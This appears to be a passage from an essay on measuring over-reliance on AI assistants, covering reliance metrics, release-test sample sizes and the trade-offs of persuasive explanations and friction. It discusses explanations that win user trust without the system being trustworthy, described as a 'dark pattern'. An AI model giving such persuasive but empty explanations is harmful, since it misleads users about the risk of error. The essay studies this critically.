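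Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the usual measures of reliance don't transfer easily to assistants. Most experiments record whether someone accepts or rejects one piece of advice, but a conversation may have no single moment of decision. Someone might be convinced by the assistant's argument for one of two options but choose the other, and it isn't clear whether that counts as reliance. For writing and coding, the researchers suggest comparing users' drafts with their final versions and tracking how much of the AI's output they adopt over a whole conversation. For persuasive answers, they suggest planting errors, recording whether people check, and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right.

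The last of these plots has a simple interpretation. If a share p of a group of answers is right, then

reliance rate = acceptance of wrong answers + p × discrimination

On a graph, discrimination is therefore the slope of the line. Using the acceptance rates from the earlier example with 100 answers, people would rely on the following shares of each group:

| Answers in the group that are right | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
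|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 68% | 88% | 84% |

The persuasive explanation raises the whole line by 20 points, while the informative one makes it steeper. This assumes that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates in both groups. If the group with more right answers also has easier questions, people's own knowledge could make the line steeper even if the explanation had no effect.

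Ibrahim and colleagues also want to judge reliance by its outcomes when there is no agreed right answer, as with career advice. They would say someone over-relied if they relied on the assistant and didn't get the outcome they wanted. This definition doesn't separate bad advice from bad luck. A patient who follows sound advice to take a drug that works for 90% of people would count as over-relying if it didn't work for her. Outcomes are still worth recording, but a test would have to compare many people who got the advice with similar people who didn't.

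A useful release test would have to report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without explanations, together with the assistant's error rate. It should include the model's own mistakes as well as planted ones, since planted contradictions may be much easier to notice. The report should also describe who took part, how much they knew about the subject, whether they could check the answers and how many did.

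The test would have to be larger than most existing experiments, but the expense would be modest for a company with millions of users. Suppose people accept 50% of an assistant's wrong answers, and its developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% in a new version. By the standard formula, this takes about 1,560 judgments of wrong answers for each version, or more than 300 people per version if each person sees five. The numbers would be higher in practice because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

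Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of harm from over-reliance on LLMs in practice, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. That explanation is plausible and is a reason to measure the harm, but it is not evidence that the harm is common, and the results might be reassuring. Ibrahim and colleagues expect measurement to remain necessary as models improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to detect.

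### Trust-building explanations and friction

People also disagree about what a test should reward. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, object to making users' trust the goal of explanation. A system can gain trust without being trustworthy, and they call explanations that do this a new "dark pattern", a design that tricks people into behaviour that doesn't necessarily serve their own goals. They cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer as evidence that people accept "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no real content. In Langer's best-known experiment, people let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier when he said he had "to make copies". The empty reason worked only when the favour was small, so the finding may apply more to unimportant decisions than to medical ones.

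Afroogh and colleagues argue that if an explanation matched a model completely, the model would already be understandable and wouldn't need explaining, so explanations added afterwards must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts verify the system's predictions instead. Their argument works against explanations that claim to describe the whole model, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. A bank can rerun its model with a different credit history and, if the decision changes, truthfully tell the applicant so without describing anything else the model does.

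The usual reply is that rejecting good advice also does harm. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations because they overestimate their own abilities or distrust machines after seeing them make mistakes. Anthropic writes that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Even Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to build patients' confidence, though presumably only in systems that deserve it.

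Whether a persuasive explanation does more good than harm depends on how accurate the assistant is and how harmful its errors are. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a persuasive explanation raises acceptance of all its answers equally. Users then accept 19 more right answers for every additional wrong one, so the explanation does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is only about 2.3 times. Friction that lowers acceptance of all answers equally is worthwhile only above these same thresholds.

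An informative explanation avoids this trade-off, but developers don't always have one, and then someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, which favours leaving that decision to them. This seems right for the traveller. The $50 is hers, and an assistant that made her read the ticket conditions every time would treat her as unable to weigh $50 against ten minutes. But a persuasive explanation also fails to respect her autonomy if it makes her underestimate the chance of a mistake, because she needs a fair idea of the risk to weigh it for herself.

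The objection to paternalism is weaker when the user's mistakes harm someone else. A loan officer may find an extra check tedious, but the applicant is the one who could lose the loan. She has the most reason to want the check, but she isn't using the assistant and nobody will ask her to rate it.
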